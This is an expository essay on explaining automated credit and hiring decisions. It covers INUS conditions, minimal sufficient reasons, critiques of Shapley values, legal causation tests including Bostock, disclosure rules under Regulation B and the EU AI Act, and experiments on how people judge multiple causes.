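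### Mackie's short circuit

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, describes experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They know that the short circuit wasn't necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. They know that it wasn't sufficient either, because nothing would have burned without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. Mackie thinks they mean that the short circuit, the material and the lack of a sprinkler were together enough for the fire, and that the other two would not have been enough without the short circuit. He called such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. (The NESS test in law uses a similar idea.)

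Suppose a third lender refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, and also anyone with both a missed payment and a short history. A missed payment is an INUS condition of refusal there, but not at our first two lenders. The both-faults lender refuses only applicants with both faults, so the pair is necessary as well as sufficient. At the either-fault lender, each fault is sufficient alone. Mackie covers these cases with the broader phrase "at least an INUS condition".

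He also thought that people who name the short circuit usually imply that nothing else sufficient for the fire was present. Iris's refusal at the either-fault lender doesn't meet this requirement, because it was overdetermined. The requirement doesn't apply in explanations of classifiers, where a decision can have several sufficient reasons.

### Reasons and changes

Let x be an applicant's file and f the lender's rule. A set R of features is sufficient for the decision if

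f(z) = f(x) for every possible file z that matches x on R.

A set of features R is a minimal sufficient reason if it guarantees the decision but would no longer do so if any feature were removed. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) notes that minimal sufficient reasons are also called "abductive explanations" or "PI-explanations".

We can also ask which features would have to change to alter the decision. A set C of features can do this if

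f(z) ≠ f(x) for at least one possible file z that matches x outside C.

If changing any smaller part of C would not change the decision, C is a contrastive explanation, also called a minimal change. The table gives both kinds of explanation for a refused applicant who has every fault the lender considers.

| The lender refuses people with | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal changes |
|---|---|---|
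| both a missed payment and a short history | the two faults together | missed payment; short history |
| either a missed payment or a short history | missed payment; short history | the two faults together |
| a bankruptcy, or both a missed payment and a short history | bankruptcy; missed payment with short history | bankruptcy with missed payment; bankruptcy with short history |

When a causal model contains only the features and the decision, the minimal changes are the causes that Halpern's stricter definition identifies.

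The minimal sufficient reasons and the minimal changes determine each other. A hitting set of several sets contains at least one member of each. Every sufficient reason must hit every minimal change. Otherwise we could make the change without touching the reason, and the reason wouldn't guarantee the decision. Conversely, if a set of facts isn't sufficient, some change to the remaining facts alters the decision, and the set doesn't hit that change. So the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal changes. Likewise, the minimal changes are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient reasons, because a change that leaves any reason intact can't alter the decision, and one that touches every reason leaves none to guarantee it.

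*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derived this result for classifiers. It means that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient reason if and only if it belongs to some minimal change, and that changing one feature alone can alter the decision only if that feature belongs to every such reason. In Mackie's cricket example, an injured wicket-keeper can't bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, but the injury was part of both, so the team would have won without it.

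### Dropping features one at a time

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard algorithm for finding one minimal sufficient reason. The algorithm needs a solver, a program that either finds a possible file that would get a different decision or proves that none exists.

1. Start with every feature in the reason.
2. Take one feature and let it vary, along with any features already dropped. Ask the solver whether the decision could change.
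3. If it could not, drop the feature. If it could, keep it.
4. Continue until every feature has had a turn.

One pass is enough. If a feature was needed when more of the file was fixed, it is still needed when less is fixed.

Suppose Leo has a bankruptcy, a missed payment and a short credit history, and the third lender refuses him. The table shows what happens when the algorithm tries his bankruptcy first and when it tries it last.

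| Step | Bankruptcy first | Bankruptcy last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drop bankruptcy: the other faults still guarantee refusal | Drop missed payment: the bankruptcy still guarantees refusal |
| 2 | Keep missed payment: the lender accepts people whose only fault is a short history | Drop short history: the bankruptcy still guarantees refusal |
| 3 | Keep short history: the lender accepts people whose only fault is a missed payment | Keep bankruptcy: the lender accepts people with no faults |
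| Reason | missed payment and short history | bankruptcy |

Both answers are minimal, since removing any feature from either would make it insufficient, but only the second is the smallest. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Whoever sets the order is therefore already selecting among causes.

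### How hard reasons are to find

Two groups introduced minimal sufficient reasons for classifiers in 2018. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche converted a classifier into a decision diagram and computed its reasons from the diagram. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva used solvers. The number of solver calls needed to find a minimal reason grows linearly with the number of features, but finding the shortest reason can be much harder.

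For a linear model, even the shortest reason is easy to find. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with 50 risk points or more, and an applicant has 62. Changing her four features could lower her score by at most 30, 15, 8 and 3 points, respectively. The last two can both vary, because she would still have at least 51 points, but letting either of the others vary as well could bring her below 50. The shortest reason is therefore the features worth 30 and 15 points. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) showed that the time needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features, because most of the computation is sorting.

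Bassan and colleagues extended this approach to neural additive models, which use a separate small neural network for each feature and add up the results. But the approach depends on each feature contributing separately. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved that finding the shortest reason may again take exponentially many checks, even if only a small, fixed number of features can interact at a time. They can still find it efficiently when the interactions overlap little. Otherwise, they look for a reason that passes a stricter test, in which a feature outside the reason may take different values in different parts of the model. Any reason that passes this test is sufficient, but it may not be the shortest.

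According to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), we can efficiently list all the minimal changes for a decision tree, but not all the sufficient reasons. For random forests and ordinary neural networks, finding even one such reason is hard.

Boumazouza and colleagues report the size of reasons, and the time taken to compute them, for networks that classify images. On one network for handwritten digits, the earlier method VERIX+ took 57 seconds and produced reasons of 160 pixels on average. Combining it with their own method reduced this to 34 seconds and 114 pixels. On a similar network for traffic signs, the time fell from 185 to 138 seconds and the average reason from 338 features to 322. On another traffic sign network, the time fell from 56 seconds to 9 but the average reason grew from 313 features to 333, although the researchers describe their explanations as consistently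 smaller. These reasons guarantee less than the definition above requires, because they hold only when the other pixels change slightly.

Progress in reducing run time depends heavily on the type of network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to ten times on small networks, but one search method in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) took hours. Credit models usually have far fewer inputs than an image has pixels, and many are linear, so run time should be less of an obstacle for lenders.

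### Sufficient reasons as a way to select causes

Unlike feature attributions, a minimal sufficient reason has a cutoff. If two of a model's forty inputs guarantee a refusal, the explanation can stop at those two. However, it must include every condition required for the guarantee. A minimal sufficient reason for a forest fire includes oxygen, because lightning and dry leaves don't guarantee a fire without it. This is close to Mill's whole cause with the redundant conditions removed, and people usually name far fewer conditions than that.

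At the both-faults lender, the only reason for Iris's refusal contains both of her faults. People would probably pick out the missed payment, but the faults are not ranked within the reason. The minimal changes don't single out a fault either, since there is one for each. At the either-fault lender, each fault is a reason of the same length, so length gives no grounds for preferring the short history. The definition also ignores normality, treating an extremely rare file exactly like an ordinary one.

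A decision can also have too many minimal sufficient reasons. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least five of ten faults, and an applicant has all ten. Any five of them guarantee the refusal, so there are 252 minimal sufficient reasons, all equally short. The algorithm would return one of them, and the applicant might think the other five faults hadn't counted against her. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) also acknowledges the general criticism that, with many features, a single reason may be too long to understand.

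### Preferences, constraints and probabilities

One remedy is to choose the order in which the software tries to drop faults. At the either-fault lender, trying the rarer fault first leaves the short history as the reason, which matches people's usual choice. But the reason at the both-faults lender includes both faults whatever the order.

Excluding files that can't occur can also shorten a reason. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with both a bankruptcy and a missed payment, and no one else, and every bankruptcy puts a missed payment on the file. The reason needs both parts if we consider all combinations, but "bankruptcy" is enough once we exclude files with a bankruptcy and no missed payment.

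These constraints can also add reasons. In the earlier example of a warning flag that always accompanies a missed payment, the flag becomes a sufficient reason for refusal even if the lender's model never uses it. This raises again the dispute over whether attributions should respect correlations. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) proposes preferring reasons with wider coverage. If the lender refuses everyone with a missed payment, "missed payment" is preferable to "bankruptcy", because it covers everyone with a bankruptcy and other people too. This preference doesn't favor the missed payment over the flag, because both cover the same people. In general, preferring wider coverage greatly reduces the number of reasons, though a decision may still have several.

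The third remedy is to accept a high probability instead of a guarantee. R is then a good enough reason if

P(f(z) = f(x), given that z matches x on R) ≥ δ,

where δ is a threshold such as 0.95. At the both-faults lender, 60% of applicants with a missed payment are refused, so Iris's reason still needs both faults. But if 97% of applicants had short histories, the missed payment would pass the threshold by itself, while the short history alone would lead to refusal only 10% of the time. The common factor would drop out, much as oxygen does when people explain a fire. Sufficiency in the necessity-sufficiency model is also a probability, and it makes the same distinction. At the either-fault lender, however, each fault guarantees a refusal, so the two remain tied whatever their frequencies.

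Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the best-known method of this kind. It tests a sample of variations on an input and looks for a small set of features that nearly always keeps the prediction the same. Bassan and colleagues note that, because it relies on sampling, it can't prove that a set is sufficient. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) studies how to compute reasons that meet a probability threshold for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and some other models.

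### Scores for features that no reason contains

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) use sufficient reasons to criticise Shapley values. They call a feature irrelevant to a decision if no minimal sufficient reason contains it, and object that Shapley values can give irrelevant features more importance than relevant ones.

The either-fault lender provides a mild example. Nora has a missed payment and a long history, and the lender refuses her. Her missed payment is the only minimal sufficient reason, so her long history is irrelevant. Compared with all applicants, her scores are

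missed payment: ½ × (1 − 0.64) + ½ × (1 − 0.10) = 0.63

long history: ½ × (0.10 − 0.64) + ½ × (1 − 1) = −0.27.

A long history makes refusal less likely for someone whose payment record we don't know, so the negative score correctly describes part of the difference between Nora and the average applicant. But it would mislead her if she took it to mean that her long history had helped in her own case, because the lender would have refused her with any history.

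Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example that is harder to defend. A model has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1. If A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is 0, the output is 1.5 when B is 1 and −0.5 when B is 0. We want to explain the output of 1 when both inputs are 1. Fixing A guarantees this output, and only changing A can alter it, so B is irrelevant. With all four combinations equally likely, the average output is 0.75 when we know neither input, 1 when we know A, and 1.25 when we know only B. The scores are

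A: ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0

B: ½ × (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25.

A settles the output but scores zero, and all the credit goes to B, which is irrelevant. A scores 0.5 against the reference with both inputs at 0 and −0.5 against the reference with only A at 0, and the two cancel. Reporting groups of references separately, as Merrick and Taly suggest, would reveal A's influence, but B would still get credit when the reference has both inputs at 0.

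Models with yes-or-no outputs can have the same problem. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes-or-no features from four upwards, there is a yes-or-no rule and an input that give an irrelevant feature the largest absolute score. Létoffé and colleagues also answer the objection that such examples are artificially abrupt by describing continuous models with the same flaw. These results show that misleading scores are possible, but they don't establish whether such scores are common in credit models.

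The critics don't blame Shapley's formula. They blame the payoff that SHAP gives it, the model's average output, and propose a different one:

v(S) = 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the decision, and 0 otherwise.

A feature then scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. In the examples above, A and Nora's missed payment score 1, while B and her long history score 0. The new scores can also rank features that belong to different reasons. Leo's bankruptcy gets 2/3 and his other two faults get 1/6 each, because the bankruptcy is sufficient alone and the other two are sufficient only together.

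Létoffé and colleagues compared the new scores with SHAP's by measuring how closely the two rankings agreed on the top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset about iris flowers. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong for the smaller datasets. Disagreement also can't show which ranking is better, since the two methods measure different things. The experiments checked sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so a set of features that passed might still fail on an input outside the sample.

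The new payoff has a drawback for causal selection because it gives Iris's two faults 0.5 each at both lenders, regardless of how common each fault is. With all applicants as the baseline, SHAP matched people's judgments at the both-faults lender by giving more weight to the missed payment, the rarer fault. The new payoff corrects the treatment of irrelevant features but also removes the influence of frequency that produced this match.

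## Legal tests of causation

Courts also have to pick causes out of many conditions, because tort law makes people pay for the harm they cause and criminal law punishes them for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts in the English-speaking world usually ask both whether the defendant's conduct was a cause in fact, meaning that it played a part in the harm, and whether it was a proximate cause, meaning that its connection with the harm was close enough to justify liability. In an example from Knobe and Shapiro's *Proximate Cause Explained* (2021), the doctor who delivered a poisoner as a baby was a cause in fact of the victim's death, but only the poisoning was a proximate cause.

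The second question explicitly involves selecting among causes. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that lawyers should use causal language only for the first. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law called Restatements, combined the two questions for 75 years under phrases such as "legal cause", but now separates "factual cause" from "scope of liability".

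### Three tests for cause in fact

The standard test is the but-for test, under which something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. By this test, Iris's refusal has two causes at the both-faults lender and none at the either-fault lender. Courts face the same problem when two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, join and burn it down. Neither fire was necessary, but judges consider it absurd to say that neither caused the damage.

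The test can also be hard to apply. Suppose someone carelessly destroys the life preserver on a tug, and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns. To decide whether the missing life preserver caused his death, a court would have to guess whether anyone would have thrown it in time and far enough. The test is easier to apply to a lender's model, because we can change one entry in a file and run the model again. But we still have to choose the new value, much as a feature attribution needs a baseline.

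The first two Restatements dealt with cases like the two fires by having courts decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in producing the harm. Any but-for cause counts as substantial. For other causes, the court has to rely on intuition, because the test doesn't define "substantial". Both of Iris's faults would presumably count at the either-fault lender, since each was enough for a refusal, but a court applying the test could still choose only one.

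The third test, NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), is more precise. Richard Wright developed it from Hart and Honoré's work. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficient for the outcome, and that would not have been sufficient without it. Each of the two fires passes, because each was needed in a set that leaves out the other. A fire that arrives after the house has burned down fails, because its set would have to include a house that is still standing, and that condition was not present.

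The table applies the tests to Iris and to Ben, who has a short history, a high balance and a missed payment. His lender refuses anyone with at least two of these faults.

| Test | Iris, both-faults lender | Iris, either-fault lender | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | both faults | neither fault | no fault |
| Substantial factor | both faults | probably both | probably all three |
| NESS | both faults | both faults | all three |

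Ben's missed payment was neither necessary for his refusal nor sufficient by itself, but it passes the NESS test because it was enough when combined with his short history, which was not enough alone. Courts impose liability in cases like this, where any two of three factors would have caused the harm.

If we describe a lender only by its inputs and decisions, a fact passes the NESS test exactly when it belongs to a minimal sufficient reason. Given any sufficient set that needs the fact, we can remove unneeded members until the set is minimal, and the fact will remain. NESS therefore also has the drawback of not ranking the causes it finds. For example, if a lender refuses anyone with five or more faults, an applicant with ten faults has ten causes of refusal.

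### Proximate cause

Proximate cause has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several common formulas, including that the harm must have been foreseeable, must not be a coincidence, and must not have come about by a freakish route. Decided cases show that these formulas aren't equivalent, although lawyers often use them interchangeably. Suppose a tree falls on a speeding train. The train would have missed the tree at a lower speed, but also at an even higher one, so the collision looks like a coincidence, and courts don't impose liability for coincidences. However, a defendant is liable for injuring an unusually fragile person, even if the fragility was freakish and the harm would not have happened without it.

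The proximate cause test applies to a defendant's conduct, so we can't use it to compare Iris's faults directly. Suppose that her short history is real but her missed payment is an error, because a credit bureau carelessly put a stranger's unpaid bill on her file. (Special statutes may govern credit bureaus, but general tort principles are enough for this example.) At the both-faults lender, the error is a but-for cause of the lender's refusal, and the refusal is a foreseeable result of the error. The bureau couldn't excuse itself by pointing to her short history, even if short histories were extremely rare. But if Iris lost the house she wanted and a roof tile hit her while she was viewing another, the bureau would probably not be liable for that injury.

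At the either-fault lender, the error passes the NESS test, but Iris would have been refused even without it. Wright and Puppe describe a separate limit on liability for such cases, under which a defendant is not liable for an injury that would almost certainly have happened anyway because of conditions nobody was responsible for. They say people often confuse this limit with the but-for test. The bureau might rely on the limit, but the outcome is uncertain, since the *Stanford Encyclopedia* reports that courts almost always impose liability when the other sufficient cause was a natural event.

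### Sex as one cause among several

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to fire people "because of" their sex, race or certain other traits. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that this protects employees from being fired for being gay or transgender. The Court read "because of" as a but-for test, in which we change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes, and it refused to select among the causes that pass. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, his sex is a but-for cause.

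The Court accepted that an event can have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, both may have caused the crash. An employer therefore can't escape liability by naming another factor, even a more important one. Congress has used wording like "solely" or "primarily" in other statutes, and could have used it to limit this law to firings solely or primarily because of sex, but did not.

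The employers objected that the men would have told a friend that they lost their jobs for being gay, not for being male. The Court agreed that they probably would have, because speakers mention what seems most relevant or informative to the listener, and listing every but-for cause would be "tiring at best". This account is close to the pragmatic view of causal selection. But the Court held that these habits of conversation do not determine what the statute means.

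The employers also disputed the comparison. They argued that imagining Gerald Bostock as a woman attracted to men changes his sexual orientation as well as his sex. They wanted to compare him with a woman attracted to women, whom his employer would also have fired. The Court replied with the example of an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. By the employers' reasoning, we should compare a woman who applied to be a mechanic with a man who applied to be a secretary. Both would be refused, so the policy would not count as sex discrimination, a conclusion nobody accepts. The answer depends on the choice of comparison, as it does with attribution baselines.

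In 1991 Congress added an easier standard to Title VII. An employee can win by showing that a protected trait was a "motivating factor" in a decision, even if it was not a but-for cause. Katz explains in *A Rosetta Stone for Causation* that the employee still needs but-for causation to get full damages. However, according to the National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock*, the Supreme Court has required but-for causation for age discrimination claims and for claims that an employer retaliated against an employee under Title VII. Bavli (2021) argues in *Causation in Civil Rights Legislation* that the but-for requirement often leaves employees unprotected.

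### A protected trait inside a model

Suppose an employer scores job candidates with a model that has forty inputs, rejects anyone below 50 points, and deducts 2 points from women. It rejects Maya, who scores 49, and Ruth, who scores 30. Maya would have scored 51 as a man, so her sex is a but-for cause of her rejection, even if it made the smallest difference of all forty inputs. Ruth would have scored 32 and been rejected anyway, so she would have to argue under the motivating-factor standard that her sex counted against her. A court might not accept that the deduction was a motive if it could not have changed the result.

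Feature attributions of the score don't distinguish the two women. If half of all candidates are women, the average deduction is 1 point, so sex contributes −1 to both women's scores relative to the average candidate. To find out whether sex was a but-for cause, someone has to change that input and check whether the decision changes.

Removing sex from a model's inputs may not remove it as a cause of the model's decisions. In *Bostock*, the Court imagined an application form with a single box for anyone who is black or Catholic. An employer who rejects everyone who ticks the box breaks the law, even if he never learns which applies. In an earlier case, an employer made women pay more into a pension fund and called this an adjustment for life expectancy, but the Court still treated it as sex discrimination. By the same reasoning, if a model uses a life expectancy estimated from the candidate's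 sex, sex can be a but-for cause of its decisions without being an input.

A gap in a candidate's career is a weaker kind of proxy. Women may have more such gaps, but we can define a gap without mentioning sex. If the model treats men with gaps in the same way, changing only the candidate's sex doesn't change the decision. The Court said that its ruling did not depend on a trait being related to sex "in some vague sense", so *Bostock* offers little help to a woman whom the model rejects for a gap. Claims like Bostock's also require intentional discrimination, which is easier to show if the employer chose to include sex than if the model learned to use a proxy without the employer's knowledge. The woman might do better under disparate impact, a separate branch of discrimination law that covers neutral rules with unequal effects.

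### What people mean by "because of"

Lawyers often defend the but-for test by saying that it "corresponds with our intuitive concept of causation", a phrase Robertson (2009) quotes in *Three Arguable Mistakes*. This match with intuition matters because citizens need to understand the law to obey it, and jurors without legal training help decide cases, as Güver and Kneer note in *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*.

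In *Ordinary Causation*, Macleod (2019) tested this claim with a nationally representative survey of nearly 1,500 jury-eligible people. Marcia McCormick describes the design in a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. Participants read a short story based on a court case, such as one about an employer who might have fired someone because of age or for another reason. In different versions, the improper reason was necessary, sufficient, both or neither. Participants then said whether the employer had fired the person "because of" age.

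A sizeable majority of respondents found causation even when the improper reason was neither necessary (a but-for cause) nor sufficient. Whether the reason was sufficient affected their answers much more than whether it was necessary. Macleod concluded that the Supreme Court had been wrong about ordinary usage, and that most people understand "because of" to mean something like "substantial factor".

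This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary speakers use the but-for test. It is weaker evidence for the substantial factor test, which leaves so much to intuition that it could fit many patterns of answers. People's usage may also be looser than NESS. If there were only two reasons, and the improper one was neither necessary nor sufficient, then the other was sufficient by itself and no minimal sufficient set contains the improper one. The survey also measured present usage, whereas *Bostock*, decided a year later, concerned what the words meant in 1964.

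Macleod's results seem to conflict with the experiments on inflation and deflation. Each fault is necessary but insufficient at the both-faults lender, and sufficient but unnecessary at the either-fault lender. If people judged credit refusals as Macleod's participants judged firings, they would more readily say "because of the missed payment" at the either-fault lender. But Icard and colleagues' participants rated a rule-breaker as much more of a cause when the outcome needed both factors. The difference may arise because Macleod asked about the reasons for one person's decision, while Icard and colleagues asked about separate events, or because people use "because of" and "caused" differently.

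### Do judges follow norms too?

Legal scholars have long disagreed about how judges identify proximate causes. Formalists think that judges determine the proximate cause as a matter of objective fact and use it to decide who is responsible. Realists think that judges first decide who should pay and then call that person the proximate cause. Knobe and Shapiro propose that judges first consider whether an act was wrong or otherwise abnormal, which affects whether they see it as the cause, and that this causal judgment affects whether they hold the person liable.

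Knobe and Shapiro open with the example of a shopkeeper who illegally sold an air rifle to a 13-year-old boy in 1924. The boy's mother tried to return it, but the shopkeeper refused, so she hid it. Six months later the boy found it, and a shot blinded another child in one eye. The court said that the shopkeeper's "active force" had not yet come to rest. Knobe and Shapiro consider this test too obscure to have guided anyone. They argue that the sale seemed to be a cause of the injury, despite everything that happened in between, because it was wrong.

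Other cases resemble supersession, in which one factor's abnormality makes another seem less of a cause. A court held a city liable for leaving a dangerous hole when someone carelessly forced a person into it, but courts did not impose liability when someone pushed a person in on purpose. Hart and Honoré's principle about voluntary acts would also explain this difference.

Knobe and Shapiro's account plausibly describes how judges think, but experiments measure causation by degrees, while a court must decide yes or no. Experimental findings and court decisions also seem to differ when either of two causes was enough on its own. In such cases, Icard and colleagues' participants leaned slightly towards denying that a rule-breaker was a cause. But courts always impose liability when two wrongdoers each did enough to cause the harm, and almost always do when the other cause was natural.

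Whether judges ought to think this way is a separate question. Wright and the legal scholar Jane Stapleton want courts to separate the factual question from the moral one. Knobe and Shapiro answer that ordinary causal judgments mix the two by nature, not because legal terms are unclear, but that doesn't show that courts should mix them. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* expresses doubt that a person's responsibility should depend on common opinions about what causation is. The experiments with silly rules strengthen this doubt, since a judge who followed people's first reactions might find Mark more responsible for a fire because he wasn't wearing a green cap.

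### Liability tests as rules for disclosure

In a lawsuit, the plaintiff names a defendant or a protected trait, and the court decides whether it was a cause. A lender explaining a refusal has no such starting point and must choose among all the inputs to its decision. Under the but-for test, the either-fault lender would have nothing to tell Iris, while under NESS a lender could have ten reasons to give another applicant. The substantial factor test would leave the choice to whoever writes the letter.

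Under NESS, Iris also gets the same two reasons from both lenders, although she needs to fix only one fault at the both-faults lender and must fix both at the other. The but-for test is more useful here because it shows whether a single change would be enough. But when no single change is enough, it doesn't show which combination of changes would be. Proximate cause would help her sue a credit bureau over an error, but it wouldn't help her qualify for credit when her file is accurate.

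NESS is more useful for checking reasons than for choosing them. Under NESS, for example, the either-fault lender could not cite Nora's long history, because that history belongs to no minimal sufficient reason for her refusal. The but-for test can also reveal a cause that a ranking would hide. If the employer sent Maya a list of the four inputs that lowered her score the most, her sex would probably not be on it, although changing it would have prevented her rejection.

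## How many reasons to give, and what a short list leaves out

Maya's imagined list had four items, and US credit rules suggest a similar length. Regulation B requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal but doesn't set a number. *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary, states that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant", but gives no evidence for that figure.

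It also forbids lenders to leave out any principal reason, which can conflict with the suggested maximum of four. If an applicant has ten equally weighted faults and one was a principal reason, then all ten were, and the lender should list them all. If a scoring model can't settle a case and a loan officer then refuses the applicant, the lender must give reasons from both stages, but the suggested maximum is still four in total.

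A second US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, does set a limit. A lender that used a credit score must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries on the applicant's credit report. These factors explain the score and not the refusal, so disclosing them doesn't satisfy Regulation B. An applicant may receive two different short lists, one of reasons for the refusal and one of factors that lowered the score.

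The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 but left the rules on reasons alone. As the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarizes them, the changes removed the "effects test", Regulation B's standard for disparate impact. They also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), an article by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the changes, lists the rules on refusal notices among the parts that stay the same. (A separate rule of May 2026 dropped reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, but that doesn't affect what they tell applicants.)

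The amendments took effect on July 21, 2026. Fair housing groups and others are challenging them in federal court. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the challengers did not ask the judge to suspend the amendments in the meantime, and that written arguments will continue until January 2027. The amendments change what an applicant can do with a reason. If a lender tells her that her history is too short, and the lender's requirement works against young people, she can no longer rely on Regulation B to challenge its unequal effects. She would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the statute, or find a state law that helps her.

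European law sets no number of reasons that an explanation must give. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the "main elements" of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The right covers decisions in which a human also took part, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide from agentliability-eu.pages.dev for companies that use such systems. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, separately gives people a right to information about automated decisions. In a 2025 judgment about a credit check, case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice held that this information must be concise and intelligible, and that a complex formula is not enough.

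It is unclear whether refused borrowers can use Article 86 yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that a July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, kept the Act's general application date except for provisions with their own dates. Under the amended *Article 113*, the general date is August 2, 2026, and Article 86 seems to fall under it. But the sections that define high-risk systems don't apply to uses such as credit scoring until December 2, 2027, so a lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before then.

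People don't seem to judge explanations with several causes by ranking the factors one at a time and then deciding where to stop, although the terms "principal reasons", "key factors" and "main elements" all suggest that procedure.

### Pairs of causes

In *Plural causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas tested whether people judge a pair of causes as a unit or combine their judgments of the two causes. The first experiment reused Quillien and Lucas's game with three urns, which produce a colored ball 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. The player drew three colored balls, one more than needed to win, and 356 participants rated how well each ball, each pair and all three balls together explained the win.

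They rated the 50% ball highest and the other two about equally, but they clearly preferred the 50% ball paired with the 95% ball to the 50% ball paired with the third. If they had judged pairs by adding or averaging the individual ratings, they would have rated these two pairs about equally.

The effect size model predicts this preference if we treat a pair as one event, which happens only when both balls are colored. If people ignore what the player drew, the correlation with winning is 0.95 for the 50% and 95% balls, because most wins come from that pair, and only 0.16 for the 5% and 50% balls. The necessity-sufficiency model also predicts the preference. Both models' predictions contain a smaller mistake about the remaining pair, the 5% and 95% balls, which participants rated lowest.

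Participants generally rated pairs higher than single balls, and the difference was larger than the models predicted. They also rated single balls lower if they had already rated the pairs. A reason that seems adequate alone may look incomplete to someone who has just seen a fuller one.

People in the first experiment may simply have preferred longer explanations, so the second, with 311 participants, tested this. The player now won by drawing two purple balls or two yellow ones, and each color had one likely ball and one unlikely ball. When the player drew all four, explanations that named two balls of the same color averaged 7.02 on a nine-point scale, and those that named one of each color averaged 4.90. Adding a yellow ball to the purple pair lowered its rating. In another round, the player drew both purple balls but only one yellow ball. All but 51 participants gave the purple pair the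 highest possible rating, and adding the useless yellow ball lowered the rating of every explanation.

Participants may have preferred matching pairs partly because the colors looked as if they belonged together. But the results show that adding something true can make an explanation worse, and a list of top scores can easily include such an addition. Leo's bankruptcy guaranteed his refusal by itself, while his missed payment and short history guaranteed it only together. If we compare him with an applicant who has no faults, the bankruptcy gets the highest Shapley value and the other two faults tie. A list of the top two would therefore contain one complete reason, the bankruptcy, and half of another, either the missed payment or the short history, depending on which the software put first. In the game, participants rated such combinations below the complete reason alone.

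Participants explained losses differently. When all four balls were white, they rated sets of three above pairs (7.37 versus 6.25), and mixing the colors made no significant difference. They answered as if the player had lost because every ball was white, although one white ball of each color would have been enough. Konuk and colleagues compare this to the sentence "the boys didn't do their homework", which people take to mean that none of them did. This explanation is tentative, and they fitted the part of the model that represents it to the same ratings.

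The instructions in this game described how to win, so participants had to work out what counted as losing. Refused applicants are in a similar position when a lender publishes its conditions for approval. They might therefore want longer lists of reasons than if the lender had published its conditions for refusal, though a game with urns is only weak evidence for this.

### What a cut-off hides

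One way to measure how much a short list of attribution scores leaves out is its coverage:

coverage = total absolute score of the top k inputs ÷ total absolute score of all inputs.

Suppose a model refuses Omar because of eight inputs. Four of them concern his debts (card balance, car loan, overdraft and monthly repayments), and each scores 0.10. The others are a missed payment (0.15), a short history (0.14), recent applications for credit (0.12) and a short time in his job (0.11). The scores add up to 0.92.

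| How the lender ranks the inputs | Top four reasons | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | missed payment 0.15, short history 0.14, recent applications 0.12, time in job 0.11 | 57% |
| With the four debts as one group | debt 0.40, missed payment 0.15, short history 0.14, recent applications 0.12 | 88% |

The separate ranking leaves out debt, although debt contributed more than the missed payment and the short history combined. This happens only because the model's builders recorded Omar's debts in four columns. Ranking those columns as a group puts debt first and raises coverage without making the list longer.

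Grouping inputs doesn't always help. If forty unrelated inputs had each counted equally against Omar, any four would account for only 10% of the total. The decision to refuse him would have no principal reasons in any useful sense, and a list of four would wrongly suggest that it did.

When calculating coverage, a lender that reports only reasons for refusal should also leave inputs that count in the applicant's favor out of both totals. If Omar's income had a score of −0.20, for example, it would have the largest absolute score of any single input, but it wouldn't be a reason for refusing him.

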